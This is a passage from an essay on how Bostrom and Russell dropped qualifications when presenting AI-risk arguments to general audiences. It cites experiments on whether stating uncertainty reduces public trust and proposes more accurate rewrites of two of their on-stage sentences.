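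A younger Bostrom would presumably have noticed the difference between "likely" and "almost certainly", but a general audience may not. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues report that earlier research found people vary considerably in what they take words such as "likely" to mean. Bostrom's hedges would therefore have conveyed less on stage even if he had kept them all. This is a good reason to drop some of them, but it doesn't excuse "a few moments later", because people largely agree on what "minutes" and "years" mean.

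The book soon reached far more people than he had expected. The New Yorker reports that Bill Gates recommended it and Elon Musk promoted it on Twitter, where Musk called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Anyone who read only Musk's tweet got the warning without the doubts in the preface.

Russell named two audiences for *Human Compatible* in the podcast. He wanted AI researchers to abandon the standard model of fixed objectives, and the general public to understand AI better instead of treating it as "magic juice" that triples a start-up's value. The interviewer, Lucas Perry, suggested a third audience, the economists, sociologists and moral philosophers whose help the problem requires. Russell agreed and said psychology was essential too.

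Different audiences need different qualifications. A member of the public mostly needs to know whether the theorem covers people like them. An AI researcher needs the assumptions to judge whether a real system could meet them. Psychologists may be most interested in the rationality condition, because Russell wanted them to study how people's choices depart from their preferences.

He said his overall purpose was to "reorient the field of AI". Someone who wants researchers to give up a method that works has a reason to present the replacement as already proven. Bostrom was also recruiting researchers, and few people volunteer for a hopeless project, which might explain why he sounded more hopeful on stage than in the book. But if he had sounded gloomier, a wish to alarm people would have explained that just as easily. An author's purpose can explain almost any change after the fact, so it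 is weak evidence about why the author dropped a particular qualification.

### From an argument to a story

The linguist Greg Myers found that the form of popular writing is one cause of dropped qualifications. In *Writing Biology* (1990), he compared biologists' articles in specialist journals with their articles in popular magazines. The specialist articles followed what Myers called a "narrative of science", in which the scientists are the main actors and the text follows the order of their argument. The popular articles followed a "narrative of nature", in which the animal or plant is the main actor and events usually appear in the order they would happen in its life.

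Hedges fit naturally into the first kind of story because it describes scientists, who can suspect, assume or disagree. The second kind describes only what the insect does, which leaves less room for hedges.

Bostrom's account of a machine climbing from mouse to genius is a narrative of nature. In the book, he reaches his conclusion about the speed of takeoff through an argument, with assumptions and alternatives. In the talk, the fast takeoff is the next event in the story, which leaves no obvious place to mention that the experts disagreed. His passage about the survey is a narrative of science, and in it he did say that "nobody really knows".

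Russell's account of the off switch has a similar form. In his TED talk and again on a 2020 slide, he presented it as the robot's own thoughts. This turned the mathematicians' assumption into one of the robot's beliefs, and audiences don't usually ask whether a character's beliefs are conditions of a theorem.

In *Accommodating Science* (1986), the rhetorician Jeanne Fahnestock found that popular accounts dropped many of the qualifications in the scientific papers they described and made the findings sound more certain and more remarkable. Writers other than the original researchers produced most of these accounts, so her study is better evidence about popular science in general than about researchers who retell their own work.

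Hedges sometimes survive in news coverage. The National Communication Association describes a study in which nearly two-thirds of cancer news contained some uncertainty. But the hedges that survive may not help readers tell strong evidence from weak. In ZME Science's *Journalists temper not exaggerate scientific claims* (2022), the researcher Jiaxin Pei says news writers tend to report the same level of certainty regardless of where a study was published.

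### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third group saw the estimate with a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower. In the table, higher scores mean more uncertainty or more trust.

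| Average rating | Estimate only | With a range | With a verbal statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the writers of the report | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain, as it should, but had no statistically significant effect on trust in the number or the writers. The verbal statement reduced trust in both. It also made the number seem much less certain than the range did, although the range showed that the true figure was probably within about 5 percent of the estimate. People told only that a number could be wrong have to guess by how much, and they seem to overestimate the likely error.

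In the four online experiments combined, the range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the verbal statement reduced it by 0.55. If trust follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the range would trust the number less than one who saw only the estimate about 54 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no effect. For the verbal statement, the figure would be about 65 percent. For trust in the source, the figures would be about 51 percent for the range and 56 percent for the verbal statement.

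Even a very wide range did little harm to trust if people also saw the central figure. In the third experiment, a news article reported that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, and trust in the number did not drop significantly. It did drop when van der Bles and colleagues wrote the same range as "±99,000" or left out the central figure. Adding only the word "estimated" had no effect on trust because hardly anyone noticed the hedge; people who saw it didn't consider the number any less certain.

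The fourth experiment used a more divisive subject, migration from the European Union. People hostile to immigration trusted the figures less overall, but they reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else. On the BBC site, readers of a real article about unemployment saw the rate as 3.9 percent, as "an estimated 3.9%", or with a range of 3.7 to 4.1 percent added. The range again made the number seem less certain without reducing trust in the number, the statisticians or the journalist.

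A later survey experiment, run during the pandemic with 10,519 people in several countries, gave a similar result. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) found that giving a range around a COVID-19 statistic slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* of the 2020 experiments says that expressing uncertainty numerically to the public "is fine", so AI forecasters have had access to this advice for some time.

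Admitting doubt may even increase trust when researchers admit it about their own work. For his doctoral dissertation, *Simplifying Science*, Jensen (2007) showed 910 undergraduates one of five news articles about cancer research, varying how much uncertainty the article contained and who expressed it. Students trusted both the scientists and the journalists more when the article contained more uncertainty and attributed it to the scientists who had done the research rather than to scientists who had not taken part. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to self-popularization, because researchers who give talks about their work can also express the doubt themselves.

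Jensen's students generally learned about as much from articles with caveats as from those without. In *Including limitations in news coverage of cancer research*, a later experiment with 1,082 people and four news stories, Jensen, Carcioppolo and colleagues also found that readers were less fatalistic when the stories included caveats.

Applying these results to AI risk requires some caution. A government statistician's range comes from a sample, whereas a range of dates for human-level AI comes from people's guesses about the future. Van der Bles and colleagues note that their experiments concern facts about the present and past, and that people generally dislike uncertainty when making decisions about the future.

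Bostrom's survey passage still shows how a speaker might use the findings. After giving the central estimate, he said "nobody really knows", which is close to the kind of vague statement that reduced trust the most in the experiments. He could have added the experts' dates for a 10 percent and a 90 percent chance. Because he thought the experts were overconfident, he would also have needed to warn that this range was too narrow.

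### What did AI researchers find convincing?

In one of the few tests of how people react to writing about AI risk, Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked roughly 28 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences to read or watch eight introductions to the subject (*What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, 2022). Participants rated each piece from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

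The researchers preferred technical pieces, usually by machine-learning researchers. Jacob Steinhardt's blog series *More is Different for AI* ranked first on all three questions. Russell's short 2014 article *Of Myths and Moonshine* ranked in the middle, and Carlsmith's recorded talk on power-seeking AI ranked last overall. The researchers often complained about philosophical approaches, an emphasis on fears, and "speculative" arguments without empirical evidence.

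Gates and Burns's results don't show that Carlsmith's probabilities put the researchers off. The eight pieces differed in author, subject, length and tone, and Gates and Burns did not compare a hedged version of any piece with an unhedged one. They also told the researchers to skip the questions after Carlsmith's talk. If the recording was his Harvard lecture, as seems likely, the group, which wanted less speculation, missed his frankest admission of doubt, when he said how much his estimate swings.

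In the LessWrong discussion of *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, commenters objected that people can like an article without changing their minds, and that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. One commenter thought the authors' reputations might explain the ratings and proposed repeating the study with the names swapped. Gates agreed that status seemed important but doubted they would have the time and money to test it.

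Another commenter suggested starting with the least controversial arguments so that people would come to the more alarming ones with an open mind. Someone else was "extremely worried" about choosing arguments because they convince people and not because they are true. The first commenter replied that he would never endorse saying anything untrue, and would be happy for opponents to persuade him in the same way. His approach is fair if people eventually hear the more alarming arguments. Viewers of a single recorded talk may not, so it matters more that each claim in the talk is accurate on its own.

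### Two sentences, rewritten

Both speakers could have kept a major qualification with almost no extra words.

| Speaker | On stage | With the qualification | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | "And a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten." | "And minutes or years later, we are beyond Ed Witten." | 10, then 10 |
| Russell | "such a robot is provably beneficial to the human" | "such a robot lets you switch it off if you never misjudge" | 9, then 12 |

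Bostrom's new sentence gives the range of times he considered most likely in the book. It doesn't need another "probably", because he had already applied one to the whole picture, and it keeps most of the joke. Ranges were also the form of uncertainty that reduced trust the least in the experiments.

Bostrom could also have mentioned the disagreement in another six seconds by saying, "The experts we asked gave it a one in ten chance of happening within two years."

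Russell's sentence is harder to correct because it combined a claim about the switch with a claim about benefit. The new version keeps only the first, which he and his colleagues had published. A friendlier ending, such as "if you're sensible", would be slightly inaccurate, since a very confident robot would ignore even a sensible adult.

The three extra words would take about a second to say but would make the result sound much smaller. A listener would immediately think that everyone misjudges sometimes and wonder what the theorem is worth. The trust experiments didn't measure this effect. Van der Bles and colleagues asked people whether they believed a number and its source, but not whether the number still seemed important.

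Russell could have used the listener's reaction to explain that real people do misjudge, that nobody yet knows how to extend the guarantee to them, and that AI researchers need help from psychologists and economists. This would have been more accurate than "provably beneficial" and given the third audience for his book a reason to join in.
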